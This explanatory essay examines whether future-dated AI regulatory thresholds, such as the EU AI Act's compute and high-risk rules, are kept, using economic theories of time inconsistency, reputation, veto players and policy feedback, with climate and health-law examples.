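# Will Scheduled AI Thresholds Be Kept? Time Inconsistency, Political Reversal and the Durability of Future-Dated Rules

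## What a scheduled threshold is and how one can fail

A scheduled threshold is a limit that a government or a company adopts now and that starts to bind later, either on a fixed date or once something reaches a stated level. Examples include a law passed this year that bans a product from 2035, and a rule that places no duties on AI developers until one of them trains a model above a certain size. AI regulation relies heavily on such limits. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its general date of application was two years later, and some of its duties cover only models or uses above a certain threshold. Some US states and several leading AI companies have adopted limits with similar delays.

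The delay gives everyone time to prepare, but it also gives the people who made the rule, or their successors, time to change their minds. Whether a limit will last until it takes effect is therefore a separate question from whether it is a good limit.

### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Thresholds are much older than AI policy. The Federal Reserve supervises US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, and the EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

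A threshold's durability is easier to judge if we separate its four parts: the quantity it measures, the level or date that triggers it, the duty that follows, and the body that can change it. In the AI Act's rule for the largest models, for example, the quantity is the amount of computation used to train the model, and the level is 10^25 operations. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) summarises the duty on developers above that level, who must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

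The threshold and the dates in this rule are changed in different ways. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can amend the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes the old figure out of date. Moving one of the Act's application dates takes a new law, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both accept. Political scientists call a person or body that must agree to a legal change a veto player, and a rule with more veto players is generally harder to undo. By contrast, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which required developers to report to the US government on models above 10^26 operations, could be undone by a president alone. The next president rescinded it.

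A trigger can also be an event. When the European Commission first proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, it wanted to link their start to the availability of technical standards. The final text went back to fixed dates.

### What 10^25 operations means

An AI model consists largely of many numbers, called parameters. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters bit by bit, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually given in FLOP, because most of these are floating-point operations.

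The total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give a useful conversion. One Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week of work comes to about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate a developer would need roughly 1,000 of these chips, running for a full year, to reach 10^25. Reaching 10^26 in the same year would take 10,000. (Real training runs fall short of a chip's rated speed, so the true requirement is higher, though newer chips are also much faster.)

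The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, while xAI's Grok-3, from 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. The European threshold is a little below GPT-4, and the American one is between the two models. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 by April 2025, but only two had passed 10^26.

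Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for basing a threshold on a quantity as abstract as training compute. More compute tends to mean a more capable model, the developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that test results, by contrast, exist only after the model does, and user numbers only after release. The timing matters because a regulator can hardly require careful handling of training data from a developer who finds out after release that the rule applied.

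Compute is a rough proxy for risk. Some very large models may be harmless and some smaller ones dangerous, so Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would choose safeguards using better evidence. There is also disagreement about what to count. The AI Act counts computation cumulatively, including any used to improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, usually added only about 1% when they wrote. Outsiders often have to estimate compute. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers it from test scores, and in its own checks those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

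### Compute, capability and deployment

The 10^25 rule is a compute threshold. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A company might promise to lock down its systems before releasing any model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. AI companies' own safety frameworks contain limits of this sort. They measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but someone, often the company itself, has to design the test and decide whether the model has failed it.

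A deployment threshold depends on how people use a system. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement (National Law Review, *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*). A developer can train a model to sort job applications without triggering these rules. The duties apply when a provider puts the tool on the market for that purpose, although lawmakers have postponed them until December 2027.

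*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute and capability thresholds as complements that serve different purposes, and a law or framework can use both. Over time, they tend to fail in different ways. A compute threshold can become outdated while everyone still obeys it, whereas a capability threshold is more open to dispute over whether a model has crossed it.

### Why the duty comes later than the law

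Legislators seldom make every rule for a new technology bind on the day they pass it, and the AI Act's preamble gives some of the reasons. *Recital 179*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, explains why the bans on the most harmful practices came first, in February 2025, while most other duties were scheduled for August 2026. The supervisory bodies had to be set up before those duties applied, and codes of practice had to be ready so that companies could show compliance on time. Many of the duties are also too general to follow without technical standards, which take years to write and turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test. The European Commission adds that a gradual start allows it to learn from the first rules before the later ones apply.

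Another, less official reason for setting a future date is that a distant duty is easier to agree on. A company that would fight a rule starting next month may tolerate one starting in three years. The legislator who votes for it can claim credit now, while the costs arrive later, perhaps after the legislator has left office. This probably gets some laws passed that would otherwise fail, but it may only postpone part of the opposition.

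A duty can apply before anyone has the power to enforce it, so there may be a third date to watch, when enforcement powers begin. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began in August 2025. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine their providers began a year later, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

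### What can happen to a threshold

Between adoption and application, and for some time afterwards, a threshold can meet any of these fates:

- Kept: the limit starts to bind at the original date or level, with the original duty behind it.
- Tightened: lawmakers bring the date forward, lower the level or add to the duty.
- Postponed: lawmakers move the date back and leave the duty as it was.
- Narrowed: the rule survives but covers fewer firms or products, or asks less of them.
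- Repealed before it applies: lawmakers withdraw the limit while it is still pending.
- Overridden: a higher authority displaces it, as when US federal law displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption.
- Left unenforced: the limit binds on paper, but no authority checks compliance or punishes a breach.
- Emptied by technical change: the text stays as it was, while the technology moves until the limit no longer catches what its authors had in mind.

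Several of these can happen to one law at once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, narrowed the definition of a "safety component" and added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whether the EU "kept" the AI Act therefore has to be judged separately for each threshold.

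The categories can also overlap, because a postponement can work as a permanent exemption for some products. Laws often exempt products that are already on the market when a rule begins to apply, a practice known as grandfathering, and under such an exemption a later date means more exempt products. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said in an interview for Soares (2026), *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system sold before the new date, for example, may stay outside the rules indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it.

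Failures of enforcement are harder to see than changes to the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. As a result, there were very few visible signs of compliance, and outsiders could not easily tell an exempt company from one that was ignoring the rule, a situation researchers call "null compliance". The effect of technical change is even harder to see, because it doesn't require anyone to make a decision. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, and a fixed compute threshold starts to miss models as capable as those it used to cover.

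### Why thresholds fail

Suppose a government announces that from 2030 every model above 10^26 operations must pass an outside safety test, but in 2030 the rule is gone. This could have at least three quite different explanations.

In one case, the same ministers are in office and the risks are what they expected, but the largest domestic developer is threatening to move abroad and the test now looks expensive. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best for a decision-maker when announced is no longer best for the same decision-maker when it is time to carry it out. In another, the opposition has won an election and never wanted the rule. This is political reversal, which also covers cases where the officeholders stay but the balance of pressure on them shifts. The two can overlap, since a lobbying campaign may be what changes a minister's incentives, but they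 call for different remedies. A government worried that it will be tempted to abandon its own rule can try to bind itself, but binding its opponents is harder and arguably less legitimate.

In the remaining story, several years of testing have shown that models of this size pose little danger, and the government raises the threshold to 10^27. The 10^26 rule is gone here too, but it would be odd to call this a broken promise. The rule was meant to catch dangerous models, and the new threshold does that better. A reasonable test is whether the original lawmakers, with the same aims but knowing the new facts, would have written the revised rule. If so, the revision carries out their commitment. The AI Act provides for such revisions by instructing the Commission to update the 10^25 figure as technology changes, and Heim and Koessler likewise argue that precautions based on compute should be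 removable if they turn out to be unnecessary. New evidence can also support a lower threshold. Even a well-justified revision leaves a company that paid early for compliance at a disadvantage to a rival that waited.

A government that abandons a rule for convenience has good reason to claim it has learned something. When the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said this was "not about backing down from the rules" and pointed to missing standards. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also cited reports of lobbying by technology firms and concerns from Washington. Both explanations could be true, but missing standards do not show that a rule is wrong, only that it is not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules were wrong because they demanded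 too much, and complains that the delay merely postponed them. If she is right, moving the date would not correct the mistake, because the rules would still require too much.

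## Time inconsistency: why a government may abandon its own plan

A government may drop its own rule without being weak or dishonest, even if the same ministers are in office and see the risks just as they did before. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) considers a government that has a settled view of the public good, knows what its policies will do, and picks the best policy open to it at every date. The paper shows that such a government can still leave its citizens worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. It was one of the two joint articles that won Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

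The problem arises because companies and households decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do later. A policy announcement can therefore change their behavior before the policy takes effect.

### Flood plains and patents

Suppose society is best off if nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, levees to protect them are worth the expense. If everyone knew the government would refuse to build levees, the flood plain would stay empty and no levees would be needed. But each prospective builder can see that if he and others build, the government will protect them. So unless a law forbids building there, the houses go up and the levees follow. The government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though nobody made a mistake and building the levees was the right decision once the houses were there.

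Kydland and Prescott's other example is the patent, which rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the monopoly mostly keeps prices up, so the best policy from then on is to cancel it and let everyone use the idea. But if a government did this every time, there would soon be few new inventions. Hardly anyone proposes it. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, which means choosing a rule and sticking to it.

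These examples differ in a way that matters for AI. The government is tempted to break its word on patents because inventors trusted it, and on the flood plain because builders did not trust its word.

Economists analyse both cases by working backwards through two periods. In period 2, the government takes what people have already done as given and picks the best policy from there. In period 1, people work out what that policy will be and act accordingly. An announcement at the start affects behaviour only if the government would still want to carry it out in period 2.

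The same point can be put as an equation. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions in the two periods, and π₂ the government's policy in period 2. A planner who could fix π₂ at the outset would choose it so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The first two terms measure the policy's effects in period 2. The final term measures the effect of expecting that policy on behaviour in period 1. By period 2, x₁ is already fixed, so the final term drops out and the government solves a different equation. The original plan and the later choice agree only if the final term is zero, which happens if the later policy has no influence on earlier behaviour, or if the earlier behaviour makes no difference to welfare.

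In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government abandons its plan because nothing makes it, in period 2, give weight to the effect its policy had on people's decisions in period 1. Short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government takes the whole future into account.

### When the planner's own preferences shift

Two decades earlier, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) had described how a person can abandon their own plan without anyone else being involved. The person must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to pleasures that are further away. As time passes, each future date gets closer and its weight changes. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that decision in 1957 only if they still give the two years the same relative weight. Strotz proved that this requires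 discounting at a constant rate, so that a pleasure t years away has weight k^t for some fixed k. With any other pattern, the person will keep changing the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead a legislator to delay a scheduled rule. The rule will cost 10 in year 5 and bring a benefit of 14 in year 7. The legislator multiplies the value of anything t years away by 1/(1 + t), which economists call hyperbolic discounting because the discount is steep at first and then flattens out. Today the cost counts as 10/6, or about 1.67, and the benefit as 14/8, or 1.75, so the legislator votes for the rule. In year 5 the cost counts as 10, but the benefit is still two years away and counts as only 14/3, or about 4.67, so the same legislator votes for a delay. Someone who discounted at a constant 10% a year would have supported the rule both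 times.

Strotz saw two sensible responses. A person can precommit, by removing future options or arranging a penalty for using them, or he can rule out any plan he will not follow and choose the best of the rest. Strotz thought people precommit less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. Legislators who write rules for a technology they barely understand have at least as much reason to hesitate before precommitting.

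Both theories end with a government that breaks its promise, but they differ on whether it should have kept it. In Kydland and Prescott's case, the early and late governments want the same thing, and both would be happier if the late one had no choice. In Strotz's case, they disagree about how much the future matters, and it is not obvious why the earlier view should prevail. The theories also differ on when to expect a broken promise. Strotz's legislator will postpone a rule even if every company is ready for it, because its costs are now near, whereas the government in the flood plain example gives in only if people have already built there.

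### Can a reputation hold the promise?

Governments make promises repeatedly, which gives them something to lose by breaking one. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how far this helps, using the case of inflation. In a slightly simplified form of their model, society's cost in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures the gain from surprising people with more of it, for instance through a temporary rise in employment.

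A government free to choose each period sets inflation at b/a. Everyone can work this out, so the inflation surprises nobody, and society loses b²/2a with no benefit in return. If people believed a promise of zero inflation and the government kept it, the loss would be zero. But once people believed the promise, the government could gain b²/2a by breaking it, a gain that Barro and Gordon call the temptation.

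The government weighs this temptation against what they call enforcement, the loss of reputation that follows a breach. In their main case, people who have been fooled once expect high inflation for one period, which causes the government a loss of b²/2a. Because that loss comes a period later, the government multiplies it by a discount factor q, which is less than 1. The temptation is therefore always larger than the discounted loss, and the promise of zero inflation fails.

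A weaker promise can survive, because a government that has promised some inflation gains less by cheating. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

π* = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

With q at 0.9, this is about 5% of the rate that would prevail with no promise at all. With q at 0.5 it is a third. So reputation does work, but it supports a less ambitious rule than the one everybody would like, and the more heavily the government discounts the future, the less ambitious that rule has to be. (The exact result depends on the form of the cost equation and on a punishment that lasts one period. A longer punishment would support a stricter promise.)

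Reputation cannot hold a government to its plan if the government hardly cares about the future, which Barro and Gordon think is more likely in wartime, or if it can regain people's trust at once. A similar problem arises when a government knows it is in its last term, because nobody can punish it afterward. Barro and Gordon also acknowledge that their theory does not determine how long people will distrust a government that breaks its word. Several lengths are possible, each with its own outcome, and they had no satisfactory way to choose among them.

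The argument from reputation is also harder to apply to AI thresholds. A central bank sets policy repeatedly, and the public can check inflation against its promise each time, whereas a threshold with a fixed start date comes due once. Reputation can protect the threshold only if companies would treat a postponement as evidence of how the government will handle its other rules, and the government cares that they would.

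### An illustration: preparing for an AI threshold

The following example puts these ideas together. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the effects of any real law.

A government announces that an AI threshold will apply in two years. Enforcing it will benefit society by 10. Enforcement will also cost society 4 if companies have prepared, and 14 if they have not, because useful products would then have to leave the market in a hurry. If the government postpones the rule, society neither gains nor loses. Preparing costs each company 3, and a company caught unprepared by an enforced rule loses 8.

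| | Government enforces | Government postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have prepared | Society gains 6; each company loses 3 | Society gains 0; each company loses 3 |
| Companies have not prepared | Society loses 4; each company loses 8 | Society gains 0; each company loses 0 |

The analysis starts at the end, on the day the rule is due. If companies have prepared, the government enforces the rule, because enforcing brings a gain of 6 and postponing brings 0. If they have not, enforcing brings a loss of 4 and postponing still brings 0, so the government postpones.

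Two years earlier, a company has to decide whether to prepare. It puts the chance of enforcement at p. Preparing costs it 3 for certain, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 8p. It prepares only if 8p is greater than 3, so p has to be above 3/8, or 37.5%.

The right value of p depends on what the other companies do. A company that expects the others to prepare also expects enforcement, so it should spend 3 to avoid losing 8. If it expects the others to do nothing, it expects a postponement, and spending 3 would be a waste. There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which no single company gains by acting differently. Either all companies prepare and the government enforces the rule, or none prepare and the government postpones it. Society is better off if everyone prepares, as long as preparation costs the whole industry less than 6.

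An industry that can coordinate will prefer the other outcome, since each company then pays nothing instead of 3. It can coordinate without a secret agreement if a trade association tells its members, and the ministry, that nobody will be ready on time. If the members believe this, they will not prepare, and the forecast will come true.

The government may not need every company to prepare. If the cost of enforcement falls evenly from 14 to 4 as the share of prepared companies rises, enforcement becomes worthwhile once more than 40% of them are ready. The government would then enforce the rule if half the companies had prepared, but delay it if only a quarter had.

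Suppose next that postponing damages the government's reputation, and call this loss R. Faced with an unprepared industry, the government now chooses between losing 4 by enforcing and losing R by postponing. It enforces if R is greater than 4. Companies can see this too, so they expect enforcement whatever the others do, and they prepare. Because the threat of enforcement is enough to make them prepare, the government never loses R or has to enforce the rule against an unprepared industry.

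The reputational damage, R, comes later, when ministers may no longer be in office. If they count it only when they stay in office, and the chance of that is s, the condition becomes s × R > 4. An R of 6 is enough for a government sure of staying. If the chance is 50%, the expected damage falls to 3 and the postponement outcome becomes possible again. R would then have to exceed 8 to prevent it. Ministers' own doubts about the next election therefore weaken their promise, even if the opposition has no objection to the rule.

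This game resembles the flood plain example more than the patent example. A company that prepares need not worry that the government will abandon its plan, as long as enough others prepare too. In Barro and Gordon's model, by contrast, the government gains most from breaking a promise that people believe, so getting everyone to believe the promise would not be enough to ensure that it is kept.

### What climate economists made of it

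The theory was well suited to climate policy because climate targets lie decades ahead and power stations last almost as long. In *Credible carbon policy*, Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003) traced the policy's credibility problem to three causes: governments have several objectives, energy investments are irreversible, and a government can later go back on a promised carbon tax or supply of emission permits.

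A companion paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003), describes how this problem deters investment. A government sets a high carbon tax to encourage firms to invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, it can cut the tax for cheaper energy, redistribution or votes, and, as with patents, those who trusted the promise lose. Firms foresee this, so they do not invest in the first place. The paper proposes a remedy taken from central banking, which is to give the decision to an institution less tempted to cut the tax.

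The competing objectives determine which way the government will be tempted. A government that wants cheap energy will cut the tax, but one that is short of money might raise it once firms can no longer avoid paying. Barro and Gordon make a similar point about taxes on capital, which look painless to a government after people have saved. So a rule can also turn out harsher than promised. Once an AI company has built an expensive testing operation, for example, its regulator might ask for more tests because the equipment is already in place.

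Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009), in *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, concluded that time inconsistency would remain a problem even if the world had a single government. To isolate the problem, they assumed away elections, interest groups and rival states, and considered one decision-maker with a long-term climate goal. The switch away from fossil fuels would not bring benefits for generations, and in the meantime financial crises, epidemics and poverty would compete for the same money. The people who had to carry out the plan would expect it to slip, so they would invest too little. A laxer target would be more believable but might not prevent dangerous warming, which was the policy's purpose. Barro and Gordon found the same tradeoff between ambition and credibility.

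Hovi and colleagues make a verbal argument that combines two mechanisms. The first is doubt among those who carry out the plan, which is Kydland and Prescott's problem. The second appears in their comparison of climate policy to an exercise programme, in which skipping any one session does almost no harm but skipping many does. This mechanism does not depend on other people's expectations, only on a series of small decisions that each look harmless. It could affect AI rules too, since a six-month delay to a safety duty might add little risk, and so might the next one.

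*Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015), a working paper, builds on Strotz's account of time inconsistency. It assumes a single decision-maker who discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future and cannot bind later choices, but can invest in things that change which choices will be attractive later. The best policy in the model is to subsidise green technology, because cheap clean power will make later emission cuts easier, and to tax "brown" technology such as drilling equipment, which makes them harder. The policy favours basic research over installing finished equipment, because research influences a longer chain of later decisions. If the decision-maker discounts at a constant rate and markets otherwise work well, the best subsidy is zero, so the whole case for intervention in this model comes from the time inconsistency.

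The published version, *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (Harstad 2020), adds that politicians may behave this way simply because they fear losing power. Suppose a party has an even chance of holding office in each future term and cares mainly about what happens while it governs. Today it gives the next two terms equal weight. If it wins the next election, the current term counts fully and the one after still counts half, so its priorities have shifted towards the present without any change in its values. Harstad finds that time inconsistency can justify subsidies about as large as those economists usually justify by pollution and other spillovers.

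In the AI example, the same strategy would mean lowering the cost of enforcing the rule against companies that have not prepared. If public investment in testing tools cut that cost from 14 to 9, the government would gain 1 by enforcing the rule even when no company had prepared. Companies would know this, so the outcome in which none of them prepares would no longer be stable.

A government that acts sensibly at each step can also make its own problem worse. *The Gas Trap* (Harstad and Holtsmark, 2024) models a climate coalition that produces natural gas. The coalition is tempted to sell more gas in the short run because it displaces coal, but investors in renewable energy anticipate the extra gas and build less, so total emissions may end up higher. A version of the model fitted to Europe suggests the effect is large enough to matter.

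These are mostly models, which show what could happen under their assumptions, not how often it does. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews 72 articles published in 21 journals since 2009. It finds that time inconsistency is still a central theme and that scholars increasingly study climate policy as a fight within each country over who bears the costs. One well-known prediction is that fossil fuel producers will extract faster when they hear that restrictions are coming. The review reports that this effect is often weaker in practice than in theory, partly because producers cannot expand quickly. That is some reason for caution about any argument that depends on companies acting promptly on their forecasts of government policy.

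### How far the theory applies to AI rules

In the models, time inconsistency leads governments to break long-term promises only under certain conditions, although it is sometimes cited as a general reason to expect this. Suppose that only the benefit of the rule changes in the illustration. If the benefit is below 4, the rule is not worth enforcing even against companies that have prepared, and announcing it was a mistake. If the benefit is above 14, the government will enforce the rule against any company, so it is in companies' interest to prepare. Companies' expectations affect the outcome only when the benefit is between 4 and 14.

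People disagree about where AI rules fall in this range. Someone who thinks advanced models could cause a catastrophe will put the benefit of a safety threshold far above 14 and see little excuse for delay at any level of readiness. Raposo's complaint that the AI Act's high-risk rules demand too much suggests a low figure, perhaps below 4. The theory's prediction depends on which figure is right, but the theory cannot settle that.

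AI rules seem to meet the condition that people act before the rule takes effect and that their actions matter later. A company that sells hiring software may need a long time to document and test its system, and the cost of enforcing the rule depends heavily on whether it has done so. The condition fits compute thresholds less well, because a developer chooses whether to train a model above 10^26 operations and can in principle put safeguards in place for that one model. It fits companies' own safety frameworks even less well, because the company that makes the promise is also the one that must prepare. The danger there may follow the patent pattern, in which governments hold back from regulating because they trust a company's promise, and the company can break it after the chance to legislate has passed.

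To abandon its plan, the government must also be free to change its mind. Kydland and Prescott suggested limiting that freedom by having Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would make discretionary policy "all but impossible". AI laws often have a delay of about that length, but it doesn't give them the same protection. Kydland and Prescott's delay also applies to changes in the rules, whereas the AI Act's delay applied only to the start of its duties. The EU adopted the amendment postponing the high-risk rules in July 2026, just before they were due in August. Under a two-year lag on changes, the postponement could not have taken effect before the middle of 2028, and the rules would have started on time.

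It is more doubtful that companies can coordinate on doing nothing. Few developers train the very largest models, which makes it easier for them to act together, and each is big enough to affect the government's decision. But the example treats all companies as identical. A company that can comply cheaply, or has already paid to do so, may want the rule enforced because its rivals will suffer more, and such companies can disrupt an industry's plan to wait. In high-risk AI, many smaller firms sell products for hiring, education and other uses. An explicit agreement would be harder there, but each firm may still decide to wait if it thinks the others will.

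The hardest condition to check is that the government has learned nothing important since it made the plan. In the models, the later choice is based on the same understanding of the world as the plan, and Hovi and colleagues explicitly allow for revising a climate plan in response to new information. In the illustration, if new evidence lowered the estimated benefit from 10 to 3, withdrawing the rule would be justified even if every company had prepared. If the evidence raised the estimate to 15, enforcing the rule would be justified even if no company had prepared.

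A rule can specify exceptions in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as no flood relief ever, from rules that vary the response with circumstances. Barro and Gordon show why the flexible kind can be better. When the gain from surprise inflation varies, their best rule allows more inflation in emergencies, and in exchange the government must be stricter than it would like in ordinary times. The public can tell a planned exception from a broken promise only if it can observe the emergency. This is harder with AI because evidence about risk often comes from the regulated companies.

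Among other remedies, Hovi and colleagues suggest that a government might deliberately avoid learning about attractive short-term alternatives to its plan. This could help with a target that the government has good reason to trust. For AI it would be reckless, because the same kind of research that might tempt a government to relax a threshold might also show that the threshold is too loose.

Missing technical standards, the reason the Commission gave for its delay, can leave companies unprepared even if they are not counting on a postponement. If preparing without a standard costs 6 instead of 3, starting is worthwhile only if a company thinks the chance of enforcement is above 75%. Quite a few companies could mostly believe the government's promise and still wait. On the due date, the government would then face the same unprepared industry, and the same temptation to postpone, as if every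 company had expected a delay.

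## Political reversal: elections, lobbying and the survival of laws

In the AI example above, the same government announced the rule and had to enforce it two years later. But if the rule's opponents win an election in between, they can repeal it without changing their minds or breaking a promise.

Companies' readiness to comply does little to prevent political reversal, because a government that sees no benefit in a rule has no reason to enforce it. Even without an election, lobbying can stop a rule from being enforced if the companies that will bear its costs have organised and the people it protects have not.

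### How parties protect rules from their successors

Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued around 1990 that fear of the next election explains much of the odd design of American government agencies. A group in power can build an agency to its liking, but "it does not own what it creates", because whoever wins next takes the agency over and may legally wreck it. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) lists the defences Moe had in mind. Today's winners write detailed statutes that leave little discretion, rely on professionals who will guard their own independence, limit political oversight and give the courts a larger role. These restrictions make the agency harder to sabotage, but they also make it work less well because they bind its creators too.

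Moe argues that uncertainty about who will win makes everyone more defensive. De Figueiredo put the argument into two mathematical models and found it only partly right.

In one model, two parties win office at random, and the winner can repeal the other's programme or leave it in place. Nothing protects a programme from repeal, as in a parliamentary system where a majority can repeal any law. An example with invented numbers and no discounting gives a party 1 for a term in which only its own programme is in force, 0 for a term with only its rival's, and 0.7 for a term with both. If each party wins half the time, constant repeal gives each an average of 0.5 a term, so both do better under a truce, which gives them 0.7. If one party wins 80% of the time, constant repeal gives it an average of 0.8, and the truce collapses. Close elections can therefore make policy more stable, because each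 party knows the other will soon be able to retaliate.

The other model lets a party protect its programme permanently, but doing so makes it less effective. Suppose there is no truce, and a protected rule is worth 0.4 in every term, whoever governs. A party that wins 80% of the time prefers an unprotected rule, which is worth 0.8 to it on average. A party that wins 20% of the time would average only 0.2 without protection, so it protects its rule. The published version of the paper (2002) concludes that in systems with many veto points, only electorally weak groups will protect their policies in this way.

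The obvious way to protect an AI threshold is to write the number and the date into the statute and give no agency the power to change them. A hostile successor government then cannot quietly raise the number, but a friendly one cannot update it without new legislation, which could be a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast.

### Veto players and deadlock

A later majority could repeal protective clauses along with the rest of a law. Moe answered that the House, the Senate and the president can each block a change, which makes American laws hard to repeal as well as hard to pass. George Tsebelis turned this into a general theory in *Veto Players* (2002). He argued that policy is also more stable when the veto players' aims are further apart.

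The distance between veto players' preferences can matter more than the number of veto players. For example, an AI rule might sit at 6 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, with three veto players who would ideally like 3, 5 and 8. The player at 8 will block any loosening and the player at 3 will block any tightening, so the rule stays where it is. If an election replaces the player at 8 with another at 5, there are still three veto players, but all of them want a looser rule and can agree on anything between 4 and 6.

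Veto players protect whatever happens when nobody can agree. If a law has a fixed application date, the duty begins on that date unless lawmakers agree to change it, so deadlock helps keep it on schedule. But if the duty starts only once an agency has written further rules or a committee has finished a standard, deadlock can stop it from ever starting. The Commission's first plan for the AI Act's high-risk rules would have moved them some way towards that weaker position by linking their start to the availability of standards.

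A party that controls every veto point may still get little done. Ansolabehere and Palmer studied significant acts of Congress from 1789 to 2010 and found that unified party control was associated with about four more such acts per Congress in the twentieth century, but only one more in the nineteenth.

### Why a pending rule has few friends

Laws can also create their own supporters, which changes the policies that later politicians find attractive. Political scientists call this policy feedback, an idea that Paul Pierson and Eric Patashnik did much to develop. The standard example is Social Security, the US public pension, whose tens of millions of recipients would punish any politician who abolished it.

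Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, written soon after the 2024 US election, connects this to lobbying. Many laws pass because a small group gains a lot from them and the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. Repeal would hurt people who know exactly what they are losing, while hardly anyone would notice the gain.

AI safety duties tend to follow the reverse pattern. Their costs fall on a few developers and suppliers, while the public benefits from a somewhat lower risk. Once a duty applies, it may gain defenders, such as firms that sell audits and companies that have paid to comply and want their rivals to comply too. Before then, it has few defenders, while its opponents already know that it would affect them.

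The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, offers some evidence on whether legal duties survive until they take effect. Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress and the courts have since repealed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions, some of which never took effect. He attributes this partly to trade-offs between enacting a law and entrenching it. One such provision was a tax on expensive employer health plans, known as the Cadillac tax, which was due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it to 2020, then to 2022, and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. Employers and trade unions had both lobbied against the tax, and the House passed a repeal bill that year by 419 votes to 6, so a change of party cannot explain the repeal.

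By contrast, the Act's expansion of Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, had covered people since 2014 and survived when Republicans tried to repeal the whole law in 2017. The comparison is imperfect, because Medicaid provides benefits and the tax only imposed a cost. The same Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0 although it had applied for several years, so a duty that mostly costs people money may stay vulnerable long after its start date.

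A law is even more vulnerable to repeal if its costs arrive before its benefits. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 expanded health cover for older Americans and charged the better-off among them for it. The charge began before much of the cover did, and Congress repealed the law the following year. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* treats the case as an exception to the rule that entitlements are among the hardest programmes to repeal.

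Even organised beneficiaries may not be able to protect a law. Ragusa thought the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had a good chance of surviving, because much of the money went to Republican districts and 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the tax credits prematurely. In July 2025 Congress ended or cut back many of those credits, though it did not repeal the whole Act.

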